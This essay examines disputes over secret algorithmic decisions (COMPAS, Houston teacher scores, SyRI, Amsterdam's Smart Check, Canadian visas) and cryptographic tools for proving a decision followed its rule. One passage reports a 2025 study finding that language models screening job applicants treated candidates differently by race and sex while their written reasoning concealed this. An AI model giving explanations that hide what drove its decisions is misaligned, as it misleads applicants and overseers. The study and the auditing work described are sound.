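Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly applied its two-year cutoff only to people who did not reoffend, which left over 40% too many reoffenders in the data. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45% to 36%. The error rates hardly change, because the false-positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend and the false-negative rate only from people who did. The share of higher-risk ratings that proved right depends on both groups. If the extra reoffenders were spread evenly, that share falls from 63% to about 54% for Black defendants and from 59% to about 50% for white defendants. The correction does not settle the dispute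 over race, but it shows that the ratings were less reliable than either side had reported.

### What Eric Loomis could check

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included Loomis's COMPAS scores, which were high on all three risk scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision.

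Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not tell whether his scores were accurate without knowing how the program weighed the information about him. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, which includes a right to review and verify the report. But it held that Loomis had been able to do so. The report listed 21 questions with his recorded answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times. He could correct those answers and use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong.

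Loomis could verify only part of his COMPAS assessment. He could confirm the number of arrests, but neither he nor the judges could find out how much the arrests added to his scores or whether the program had calculated the scores correctly. Loomis and the State also disagreed about how COMPAS used his sex. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the State said that it assessed everyone alike and then compared men with men and women with women. The court never settled the disagreement, but it accepted the use of sex because it thought this made the predictions more accurate for both sexes.

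Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the decision but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how the tool worked, and "few answers were available". The court had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

Instead of requiring disclosure, the court restricted what judges may do with the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may a score be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community under supervision. Any report that includes COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

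- the developer has kept the formula secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population;
- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Loomis lost partly because the trial judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without the risk scores. The judge had named the scores among the reasons for refusing probation, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that the judge had given them little or no weight. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, 2017).

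The warnings may stop judges from trusting the scores too much, but they don't help anyone find a wrong score, because a miscalculated score comes with the same warnings as a correct one. As it did with the secrecy, the court told judges to bear the possible racial disparity in mind. It did not require anyone to measure the disparity in Wisconsin.

### Whether secrecy was the greater wrong

In *Machine Bias*, ProPublica reported the racial gap and added that neither defendants nor the public could see what might be causing it, because Northpointe did not disclose its calculations. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue that the debate about racial fairness distracted people from the more important problem of secrecy. That debate may never end, because the definitions of fairness conflict. Transparency is easy to achieve, because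 researchers have built models from age and criminal history that predict reoffending as well as secret ones do. These models are simple enough for a judge to memorise.

Their most persuasive example is Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner whom New York's parole board refused to release after someone had made a mistake on his COMPAS form. He noticed the mistake only after the refusal. He could check his inputs, which the Wisconsin court thought sufficient for Loomis, but he could not show that the mistake had changed his score because he didn't know how the score depended on that answer.

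Such mistakes may be common. The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 questions, so if staff get 1% of the answers wrong, the average form has more than one mistake. Northpointe, now called equivant, has pointed out in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the questions concern a person's needs and do not affect the risk scores. Many mistakes would then not change the scores, but a prisoner who finds one can't easily tell whether it matters.

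Rudin and colleagues also found people with very low scores despite long criminal histories. One person with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, had a violence score of 1, the lowest possible. The researchers suspected data errors but could not confirm them without the scoring formula.

Secrecy also made the evidence about race harder to interpret. ProPublica had calculated that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk score, after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later offending. But it adjusted for age using only three age bands. Black defendants in the data were younger, with a median age of 27 against 33 for white defendants, so a crude adjustment for age can make an effect of age look like an effect of race.

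To find out how COMPAS used age, Rudin and colleagues looked at people with no known criminal history before the current arrest, who should have the lowest scores for their age. According to Northpointe's documentation, the score changes linearly with age, so these lowest scores should fall by the same amount each year. Instead, the raw score for general reoffending fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33 but only 0.021 a year after 50. After the team subtracted this age curve from the scores, knowing someone's race barely improved their predictions of what remained. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race only weakly, if at all, apart from race's connection with age and criminal history.

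This reconstruction gives good reason to doubt ProPublica's 45% figure, but it can't establish how the COMPAS formula works. Rudin and colleagues had no data on the 22 items about work, education and drug use that go into the scores, and they say that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm their hypotheses.

They also tested a transparent rule that predicts a new arrest for anyone aged 24 or under. Its false-positive rate was higher for Black defendants and its false-negative rate was higher for white defendants, each by about 10 percentage points. The rule therefore also fails ProPublica's test, although it doesn't use race. But the gaps for COMPAS were about 20 points, so the comparison doesn't fully explain them, and wrongly jailing someone is no less harmful when the rule is based on age.

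Replacing COMPAS with the age rule would have fully resolved Rodríguez's complaint, since he could have checked his result in a second, but it would only have narrowed the racial gap. There is a good case for addressing secrecy first, because it makes every other problem harder to investigate. But secrecy was not necessarily a greater wrong than the racial gap for the 805 Black defendants whom COMPAS rated as higher risk and who were not arrested again.

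### Houston's teachers and scores nobody could reproduce

Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a program from the company SAS that estimates how much each teacher has improved students' test results. Courthouse News reports that soon after adopting it in 2012, the district announced a goal of firing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS kept its algorithms secret from both the teachers and the district.

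Seven teachers and their union sued the district. Public school teachers with a contract have a property interest in their jobs, so the district owed them due process. The plaintiffs argued that due process included enough detail about the reasons for a dismissal for a teacher to show that it was a mistake. They did not have to show that the scores were worse for women, Black teachers or any other group.

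In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed a procedural due process claim over teachers' evaluation scores to proceed but rejected other claims, including one based on equal protection. Judge Stephen Smith observed that a score could be wrong for many reasons, from data-entry mistakes to faults in the computer code. Without the data and the formula, a teacher could not reproduce the score to find such errors. The scores also depended on one another, and the district had told teachers that it could not promptly correct a single score because a new analysis might change everyone else's.

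Smith did not order SAS to reveal its formula. He wrote that when a public agency makes high-stakes decisions with a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the algorithm secret. By this reasoning, any right a company has to keep its formula private does not entitle a school district to use that formula to fire people.

The district settled in October 2017. It agreed not to use the scores to dismiss a teacher as long as the teacher could not independently test or challenge them, according to the union's press release, reproduced in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017). It also paid $237,000 towards the union's legal fees, according to *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (American School & University, 2017). In a statement published by the American Federation of Teachers, the union's side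 said the agreement would in practice end dismissals based on the scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

The Houston settlement sets a stricter standard than the Wisconsin ruling, because teachers must be able to test the score itself, whereas Loomis could only check the inputs and see the result. The cases also differed in how much the scores mattered, since the Wisconsin court thought Loomis would have received the same sentence without his. Neither case established that a particular score was wrong. Houston settled before trial, so no court had to decide how accurate the ratings were or whether they disadvantaged some groups of teachers more than others.

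### SyRI and the discrimination nobody could test for

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for people likely to commit benefit or tax fraud. It let public bodies combine up to 17 broad categories of data they had previously kept apart, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*. A foundation replaced names with codes and ran the data through a risk model. People the model flagged could then become the subject of a risk report recommending investigation.

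Civil society groups, a trade union federation and two individuals sued the State. The government refused to disclose the model or its risk indicators, arguing that people who knew them could change their behaviour to avoid detection. The law did not require officials to tell people that a risk report about them existed.

On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the State may use new technology to fight fraud. But an interference with private life must strike a fair balance, and the court found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", according to its summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*. The court also considered that a risk report significantly affected the person it concerned,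 whether or not the State intended it to, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands*.

Jacobson (2020) reported in *Dutch anti-fraud system violates human rights, court rules* that the claimants said the government had used SyRI selectively in low-income neighbourhoods. The court did not find that SyRI discriminated, but it recognised a risk that the model would make unintended connections with people's poverty or migration background. It could not test this without seeing the model's indicators. According to a University of Antwerp summary, this risk was a main reason the court required safeguards and verifiable insight into how the model worked.

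The judgment thus gives a reason for verifiability that the Houston case did not depend on. Teachers in Houston wanted to check their scores because the scores might be wrong. In The Hague, people also needed to examine the model to find out whether it burdened some groups unfairly. Even complete figures on investigations by neighbourhood would not have settled that, because officials had chosen the neighbourhoods beforehand.

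The State's worry about fraudsters is reasonable for some indicators. If a model flags people whose water use is too low for the number of residents they declare, someone who knows this could leave a tap running. This is a good reason not to publish every threshold, but a weaker reason not to tell people that a report about them exists, and it hardly applies to letting an independent body inspect the model in confidence.

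### A refused phone contract in Austria

The EU's Court of Justice addressed the conflict between explanation and secrecy in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had rated the customer's finances inadequate. The customer asked the agency for meaningful information about the logic involved, as the GDPR allows, and the agency resisted.

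The Court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this duty, because most people would not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent different data about them would have led to a different result. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her if she had not missed a payment last March.

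The agency had also cited trade secrets as a defense. Under the ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court added that national law may not exclude access as a general rule when a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did.

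A right to know what his score would have been with the correct answer on the form would have helped Rodríguez more than the ruling in *Loomis*, because he could have shown that the mistake mattered. In Houston, a judge could have examined the formula without publishing it, which would have been less drastic than giving up the scores.

The customer still has to trust the agency's explanation unless the authority or another expert compares it with the program and the customer's file. The Court also did not address distribution, because it had no reason to ask whether the agency gave some groups worse assessments than others. An explanation of one customer's result would not reveal such a difference.

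### Amsterdam's open experiment

Amsterdam tried to avoid both kinds of failure when it built Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to review more closely. City officials let reporters examine the model, and in June 2025 MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of it.

The model used 15 characteristics of an applicant, and the developers left out sex, age and nationality. They chose a type of model that can show how much each characteristic contributes to a score. The city consulted outside experts and its Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the project, but the city went ahead with a trial.

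Before the trial, the developers tested the model for bias on past cases. It wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Dutch nationality or a non-Western background more often than others, even though nationality was not one of its inputs. They corrected this by giving some past cases more weight in training, and the gap largely disappeared in their tests.

In 2023, the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Smart Check wrongly flagging Dutch nationals more often than other nationals and women more often than men. It also flagged more people for investigation than the city had wanted, and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigating. The city ended the project that November.

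The correction had worked on old cases but failed on new ones. Part of the reversal could be due to chance, since the model flagged only some of the 1,600 applicants and a few cases can shift a subgroup's rates. The new applicants may also have differed from the people in the training data, whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate in the past. In either case, a good result in a developer's own test does not guarantee equal errors in use.

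Amsterdam's openness exposed the unequal errors before the model had become part of the city's routine, though it did not prevent them. With SyRI, by contrast, the State's secrecy left even a court unable to say whether any bias existed. But Amsterdam was open mostly with experts, advisers and journalists, and an applicant whom the model wrongly flags also needs to learn about the flag and have a chance to answer it. Consulting people also does not give them control, as the Participation Council found when the trial went ahead.

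### Canadian visa applicants and their guesses

Public documents about an automated system can fail to inform the people it affects most. Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort applications for temporary resident visas by complexity, and it has published an assessment of the system. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares that assessment and an official peer review with applicants' discussions on Reddit.

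The safeguards look substantial on paper. Officials kept the model as a decision tree partly because it is easier to explain than the alternatives reviewers had suggested. It can automatically find routine applicants eligible, but only an officer can refuse anyone. Officers don't see the model's rules or analysis, so its assessment of an applicant should not influence them. The department reports bias tests, logs and audit trails, and rates the system's effects on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

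Much of this is hard for an outsider to confirm. The assessment has 65 questions about risk, but only nine ask for a long written answer, and the department has not published many of the tests and records it mentions. It also gives little detail about which features the model uses or how it separates simple applications from complex ones.

Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums, of which about 5% concerned temporary visas. One poster described a friend who only wanted to change planes in Canada, with a layover of about four hours. The friend had reported having C$1,500 for the stay. According to the refusal letter, his assets were insufficient for the purpose of his travel, and the poster asked whether that sum was not enough. The letter did not specify how much money would have been sufficient, so the friend couldn't use the stated reason to check the decision.

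Applicants tried to work out the hidden rules from one another's results. They advised each other to submit proof of property or a letter from an employer, and asked whether a US visa would speed up the decision or whether a family should apply together. When the official estimate of the waiting time rose from around 210 days to over 390, they compared it with their own waits, and one reported an answer after 270 days. Some had plans that depended on when the decision came, such as taking a job or having a parent visit for a birth, so a long delay could harm them as much as a refusal.

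This kind of guesswork helps people with ordinary cases more than people with unusual ones, who have few similar cases to compare with their own. Das and colleagues warn that it could also tempt applicants to shape or misstate their circumstances to fit what they think officers want, which would mean more checks and longer waits for later applicants.

The posts are not a fair sample of applicants, since someone who got a visa quickly has little reason to ask for advice. They also can't show that the model caused the confusion, because only officers refuse applications, and an officer without software could write an equally vague letter. The model affects waiting times more directly, because it speeds up routine cases and leaves the others in the queue.

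It is unknown whether those delays fall unfairly on some nationalities. Applicants often suspected that their passport mattered, but the study has no approval rates or waiting times by nationality, and the official assessment addresses differences between men and women more than those between countries. Canada's case therefore provides almost no evidence about how outcomes are distributed, though its evidence about the process is good.

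### How far the records can be generalised

These systems all attracted attention for a reason, so they may not resemble the many others that nobody has examined. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) collected a larger set of 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in 19 countries from 2012 to 2025. He compared their outcomes by how much evidence about the system the challengers had obtained. A judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000 counted as a win.

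| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among the resolved cases, challengers with at least some access won 93% of the time, and those with none won 9%. All six losses with full access concerned online platforms, where evidence did not help because the law did not recognise the claim. A US statute known as Section 230 protects platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

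The gap between 93% and 9% is too large to take at face value, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers prefer strong cases, and people who can't get evidence often don't sue. His classification probably widened the gap too. In doubtful cases, he recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and such challengers were already more likely to win. Only 11 of the resolved cases involved challengers without access, and one researcher did all the coding. Stewart also attributes the phrase "a significant problem" to the Wisconsin Supreme Court as a whole, but it was Abrahamson's, and she was describing the justices' own understanding of COMPAS.

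In the Houston and SyRI cases, the challengers succeeded because they could not examine the system. People without that access may lack the evidence to prove that a score is wrong, but this lack of evidence can be the whole basis for claiming that nobody should have to accept a score they can't check.

Individual cases are better suited to showing what is possible, and these two show that procedural and distributive injustice can each occur without the other. The Houston teachers had a sound complaint about procedure that would have remained even if every group of teachers had received the same average score. Amsterdam disclosed its model and tested it for bias, but the errors still fell unequally.

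Known cases are a poor guide to how often procedural or distributive failures occur, because the way cases come to light affects which failures we see. ProPublica could calculate error rates in Broward County because Florida has strong open-records laws, and a similar gap in error rates between groups elsewhere might go unnoticed. Procedural failures are easier to document when a public body is involved, since courts can require it to give reasons. An applicant who assumes a private lender's faulty score is right may never complain. To estimate how common these failures are, researchers would need a random sample from a list of the systems in use, with access to both outcome records and individual case files.

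## Cryptographic and other proof that a decision followed its rule

Companies and governments often refuse that kind of access because it would expose their formulas and other people's private files. The judge in Houston thought the remedy for an unfair secret formula was to stop using it but keep it secret. Cryptography instead lets a bank prove that it followed a particular rule without showing anyone the rule.

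### Why publishing the code is not enough

A bank could try to let others check its decisions by publishing its program's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that publishing the code is often neither sufficient nor necessary.

Most people can't read code, and even experts often struggle to work out what a program will do. If the bank trained a classifier, the code may show only the learning method and not the rule learned from the data. Even an applicant who fully understands the published program can't tell whether the bank ran it on her file. Letting each applicant check her own result would not expose favouritism, since someone who got a loan against the rules has no reason to complain.

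Programs that use random numbers are especially hard to check. The US State Department runs a yearly lottery for 50,000 immigrant visas, and its software appeared to take random numbers from the computer's operating system. Running it again would have produced different winners, so nobody could have confirmed from the code that a draw was honest. Some applicants suspected that the government chose the winners, and winners could face reprisals at home from people who saw a visa as a sign of secret collaboration. The 2012 lottery initially reported wrong results because of programming errors and lax management.

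Publication can also do harm. It can help cheats avoid detection, as the Dutch government feared with SyRI. A bank that published the files behind its decisions would expose its customers' finances. The case for secrecy is weaker where a simple public rule works as well as a secret one, as Rudin and colleagues found for predicting reoffending. But people would still need to know that officials had followed the rule.

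### Procedural regularity

Kroll and colleagues propose a more modest goal than full disclosure. Procedural regularity means that the bank applied the same rule, fixed in advance, to everyone. They break it down into four conditions:

- The bank used the same rule for every decision.
- It settled the whole rule, and recorded it reliably, before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs could reproduce each decision.
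- No interested party controlled any random choice.

The second condition guards against rules that look general but are written to target a particular person. A tax office that gave extra weight to one postcode, one sex and one birth month might single out a taxpayer without naming her. Kroll and colleagues trace this concern to due process, which since the nineteenth century has required general rules instead of rules made for one case.

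A bank can show that it met these conditions by publishing everything. To show this while keeping the rule secret, it needs two cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs.

### Commitments

A commitment works like a sealed envelope left with a third party. A bank puts its rule in the envelope in January. If a court opens the envelope in June, everyone can see that the rule has not changed.

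In the digital version, the bank feeds a file and a long random number, called the opening key, into a public mathematical function. The function returns a short string of characters, which the bank publishes. Changing a single comma in the file would produce a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find another file and key that produce the same one. This makes the commitment binding. It is also hiding, because nobody can work out the file from the string. The random key matters most when the file is easy to guess. If the bank left it out, anyone could feed "approved" and "refused" into the function and see which result matched the published string.

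Commitments alone leave one gap, because the bank could seal a meaningless file or later claim to have lost the key. A court would then know the bank had misbehaved, and could assume the missing rule was unfavourable to the bank, but it would not know what the rule was. It would be better to check at the time of the decision that the sealed file contains a working rule and that the bank used it.

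### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret information is true without revealing anything else. Computer scientists first described such proofs in 1985. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) introduces the idea with a story about a pine tree.

A man tells a mathematician that he can see at a glance how many needles are on a tree. To test him without asking for the number, she secretly pulls off a handful of needles. He looks at the tree again and tells her how many she took, and she counts them to check. If she might have taken anything from 1 to 100 needles, a bluffer has one chance in 100 of guessing right, and one in 10,000 of doing it twice. If he is right every time, she has good reason to believe him, even though his answers tell her only how many needles she took.

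The story has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof. An honest prover can convince the verifier (completeness), a dishonest one almost certainly can't (soundness), and the verifier learns only that the claim is true (zero knowledge).

A bank has to prove a more complicated claim, such as "I know a rule and a file that match these commitments, and the rule refuses this file." Computer scientists have known since the early 1970s how to turn any claim that a computer can check into a colouring puzzle, and in 1986 researchers used this to design a zero-knowledge proof that works for all such claims. The puzzle is to colour each point in a network red, blue or purple so that no line joins two points of the same colour. It has a solution only if the claim is true, and the bank can work out the solution from its secret rule and file.

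To convince an auditor, the bank proceeds in rounds:

1. It swaps the three colours around at random, so that red might become purple.
2. It commits to the colour of every point separately.
3. The auditor picks one line at random, and the bank opens the commitments for the two points at its ends.
4. If the colours match, the auditor rejects the proof. If they differ, another round begins.

If the puzzle has no solution, at least one line must join two points of the same colour. With 1,000 lines, the auditor has at least one chance in 1,000 each round of finding such a line. A false claim would go undetected through 10,000 rounds at most about once in 22,000 attempts, and more rounds make that as unlikely as the auditor wants. She never sees the whole solution, because the bank swaps the colours again each round and she sees only two different colours.

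Practical systems use much faster methods. In many of them, the bank posts a single proof that anyone can check later without contacting the bank, provided everyone trusts a string of random values agreed on beforehand.

### Proving one refusal

Suppose the bank keeps its rule secret. It approves people with an income above $30,000 and no missed payments in the past two years, and refuses people with lower incomes or with two or more missed payments. It can lend only a little money to people with enough income and exactly one missed payment, so it holds a draw that gives each of them a 25% chance of approval. The woman who missed a payment last March is in this draw.

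In January, before anyone applies, the bank publishes a commitment to the program that contains this rule. It also commits to a secret random number and announces which public source of randomness it will use, such as a US standards agency that publishes new random numbers every few minutes.

In April, the woman applies. Her form asks her to choose a number, and she writes 4071. The bank commits to her inputs, which are her income of $34,000, one missed payment, her chosen number and her application number.

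After applications close, the public source publishes its number at the announced time. The program combines it with the bank's secret number, her 4071 and her application number to produce a seed, from which it calculates her draw. She needed a draw below 0.25 and got 0.62, so the bank refuses her. The bank commits to this decision and produces a zero-knowledge proof that applying the rule sealed in January to the inputs sealed in April and the numbers fixed for the draw gives this decision. It sends her the proof and the opening keys for her inputs and the decision.

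The order of these steps prevents a rigged draw. The bank sealed its number before it saw hers, and neither could know the public number when they fixed theirs. Kroll and colleagues recommend mixing several sources of randomness because people may distrust any single one. The concern is realistic, since an employee of an American lottery association was convicted of tampering with the computer that drew the winning numbers.

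| | Can check | Has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | That the bank recorded her income and payments correctly, and that the rule sealed in January produced her refusal | What the rule is, and whether it is fair |
| Public | That the bank sealed one rule before anyone applied, and that every published decision came from it | The contents of the rule and the files, and whether the bank also made decisions off the record |
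| Court | All of this, plus the rule itself, after ordering the bank to open its commitments | Whether the recorded facts are true, which takes ordinary evidence |

Kroll and colleagues note that officials running the visa lottery could add an entry that belongs to no real applicant and later give its place to someone they favour. Proving that the list contains only real applicants requires further methods, which researchers developed for electronic voting.

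The woman could also verify every step of the proof and still not know that her missed payment put her in the draw. The bank owes her reasons separately, although it could use the same technique to support them, for example by proving that the sealed rule would have approved her without the missed payment. It could also prove that the result would have been the same if the file had recorded her as a man. This would rule out one direct form of disparate treatment, but not the use of other features that stand in for sex.

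### Proofs about trained models

A rule about income and missed payments takes a few lines of code, but a trained model may contain millions of numbers, called parameters. The larger the model, the more computation it takes to prove that it produced a particular result.

The most direct proof shows that a committed model gave a certain output for a certain input, which is what procedural regularity requires for each decision. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) report in *FairZK* that zkLLM can do this for a large language model. Other proofs concern fairness. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) designed *FairProof* to certify that a model treats an applicant and people similar to that applicant the same way. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) presents OATH, which proves that a model satisfies a group fairness metric on a committed set of data. FairZK itself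 proves an upper limit on the gap in demographic parity.

| System | What it proves | Size of model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One output came from the committed model | 13 billion parameters | 15 minutes, with graphics processors |
| FairProof | One person's result would not change within a certain distance | About 130 parameters | About 1.2 minutes per person on German credit data |
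| OATH | A group metric holds on a set of data | 62,000 parameters | About 4 days (estimate) |
| FairZK | The demographic parity gap is below a calculated limit | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds on a laptop |

The figures come from different computers and concern different claims, so they can't be used to rank the systems. They show that proving a single decision by a large model was possible by 2025, though at zkLLM's speed a bank would have needed 50 hours to prove its decisions on 200 applicants.

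FairProof gives each applicant a certificate showing how far another person's features, ignoring protected attributes such as sex, could be from the applicant's before the model might give a different result. If the certified distance is 0.3, everyone within 0.3 of the applicant gets the same result, whatever their sex. A bank using FairProof also commits to one model in advance, so it can't use a different one for some customers. In tests, models trained in a way known to encourage fairness had larger certified distances than models that fitted their training data too closely.

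However, a small distance is not evidence of discrimination. Any useful classifier accepts some applicants and rejects others, and an applicant near the boundary has a small distance even if the model ignores sex completely. If a model rejected everyone, every applicant's distance would be infinite.

Cryptographic proofs can also cover how a model was trained. One method lets the owner of a decision tree, a model built from a series of yes-or-no questions, prove that its training followed a procedure designed for fairness. Proofs of training could also help with predictive multiplicity. If the bank had committed to its data, learning method and random seed beforehand, it could show that it had not trained many models and picked the one that refused a particular person.

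### Proof that a group metric holds

A proof that the bank followed its rule when it refused one woman a loan concerns procedure. The bank could also commit to the files of all 200 applicants in the loan example and prove, without revealing any file, that its model approves 56% of group A and 38% of group B. This makes a distributive claim verifiable, but the woman still wouldn't know whether the bank followed its rule in her case. Valid proofs for each of the 200 decisions wouldn't show how approvals were distributed between the groups, either. A bank can offer both kinds of proof, and if both refer to the same commitment to the model, applicants know that the model used in their cases is the one with the stated gap in approval rates.

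The simplest way to prove a gap is to prove the model's output for everyone in the data set. This takes longer as the model and the data grow, and it shows only what happened on those data. FairZK uses the model's parameters and summary information about the groups instead of running the model on individual cases. The summary information covers how far apart the groups' average features are and how far individuals stray from the average. Census figures may supply it.

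From this information, FairZK calculates the largest gap that could result. A neural network processes its inputs in layers, and each layer can magnify a difference between the groups. In a simplified case where the groups start 0.5 apart and each of three layers can at most triple the difference, the limit is 0.5 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 13.5. The real gap will usually be far smaller, because real data do not push every layer to its extreme.

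That is a serious weakness. The gap between two approval rates can never exceed 1, but every limit calculated in Zhang and colleagues' experiments was above 1, and the lowest for neural networks was 9.95. Such a proof therefore guarantees nothing about the gap that isn't already true of every classifier.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are loose and propose using them as scores for comparing models with the same structure. On an income data set, three networks with real gaps of 0.138, 0.095 and 0.007 scored 98.4, 57.0 and 54.8. The scores rank the networks correctly, but the last two are almost equal even though one gap is more than 13 times the other. The proof guarantees that the bank calculated its score correctly, but the evidence that a low score means a small gap comes from experiments like this one.

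For a small model, the bank may do better to prove the gap directly, which would establish the actual gap on the data. Zhang and colleagues also tried this on the income data, which cover about 45,000 people, and the proof took 40 seconds for a three-layer network. With the 1,000 people in the German credit data, it took less than a second. Neither method can show which refused applicants would have repaid, so equal opportunity and equalized odds remain harder to prove than demographic parity.

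### Auditing without the company's help

All these proofs need the company's cooperation. Without it, an auditor can send test cases to the system and count the answers, but this gives an estimate rather than a proof. A good estimate takes many realistic cases, and the hospitals, employers and campaign groups that hold them often can't share them because the data is private.

In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) propose that such organisations audit a language model together. Each one submits its own cases and shares only four numbers: how many cases it submitted from each of two groups, and how many in each group received a positive answer. The organisations add up these counts before calculating the gap between the groups, because averaging their separate gaps can mislead. Suppose one organisation sees positive answers for 9 of 10 people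 in group A and 80 of 100 in group B, while another sees 30 of 100 and 2 of 10. Each finds group A ahead by 10 percentage points, but the combined counts are 39 of 110 for group A and 82 of 110 for group B, which puts group A 39 points behind.

Some of the auditors may secretly work for the company. In one simulation of a simple version of the method, two dishonest auditors alongside 20 honest ones made an unfair model look fair. The proposed system, Auditopus, therefore works in rounds and gives less weight to auditors whose reports don't fit their own earlier ones. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, it never passed a model that was moderately or very unfair. It did less well with models close to the limit, where a small error changes the verdict. It also assumes that the dishonest auditors don't coordinate with one another and that the company answers test cases as it answers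 ordinary ones.

Like FairZK, Auditopus deals with demographic parity, so it would help an investigator more than someone who wants to challenge one refusal.

### A right to test one's own case

Stewart, who compared the 168 legal disputes, argues that the law has concentrated too much on explaining decisions and too little on letting people challenge them. An applicant told that she has an "insufficient credit history" may understand the refusal but have no means of showing that it was wrong. He distinguishes five points at which a challenge can fail:

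- Nobody tells the person why the decision went against her.
- She gets an explanation but no evidence to test it.
- She has evidence but nowhere to take it.
- She can appeal, but the reviewer follows no clear standard.
- She wins the appeal, but nobody corrects the decision.

He counted lack of access to evidence as the main obstacle in about three-quarters of the disputes, and lack of any explanation in only 7%. The second figure may be too low, because people who never learn why a decision went against them may never sue.

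His remedy is a set of evidentiary rights, above all a right to change the system's inputs and see whether the result changes. The woman could remove the missed payment from a copy of her file and run it again, then put the payment back and change only her sex. She could do this without seeing the bank's formula or filing a lawsuit first. In the riskiest fields, a licensed representative would do the testing for her.

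The cryptographic proof shows that the sealed rule led to her refusal, but testing changes to her file would help her find out what made the difference. She needs to know that she is testing the program that refused her, so the bank should prove that each test used the rule it sealed in January. It should also reuse the random number from her original draw. Otherwise she might get a better result by luck and wrongly credit the change in her file.

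The right has a drawback for the bank, because enough tests would gradually reveal its rule. This matters most where people could exploit the rule, as in tax enforcement. Limiting the number of tests would reduce this risk, but would also make it harder for the applicant to find an unusual fault. And many applicants would have to pool their results to learn how approvals are distributed between groups, because one person's tests can't show this.

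### When the system gives its own reasons

A language model can decide on an application and then write out reasons for its decision. Those reasons are also generated text and may not match what influenced the decision, so testing is still needed.

In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had leading language models screen job candidates whose applications differed only in signs of race or sex. When the instructions included realistic details about the employer, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. In their written reasoning, the models commented on qualifications but did not mention race or sex, so a rejected candidate who read it could not have told that either had affected the decision.

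A zero-knowledge proof could establish that a committed model wrote both the decision and the explanation, but the explanation could still be wrong about the cause. Karvonen and Marks found the effect by changing the applications and comparing the results, and Stewart wants applicants to be able to do the same. A single comparison for one borderline candidate might miss an effect that is clear across thousands. A feature attribution is at least calculated from the model itself, so a bank could prove that it did the calculation correctly, though not that the result is easy to interpret. Companies can game both explanations and audits, so neither should be the only check on an important decision.

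### Unjust rules and false inputs

The main objection to such proof is that a bank can follow an unjust rule perfectly. The bank that judges group A by savings and group B by phones could seal that rule in January, apply it to everyone and prove that every refusal followed it. Kroll and colleagues accept that procedural regularity doesn't make a rule good policy, and that a program can match an unlawful specification.

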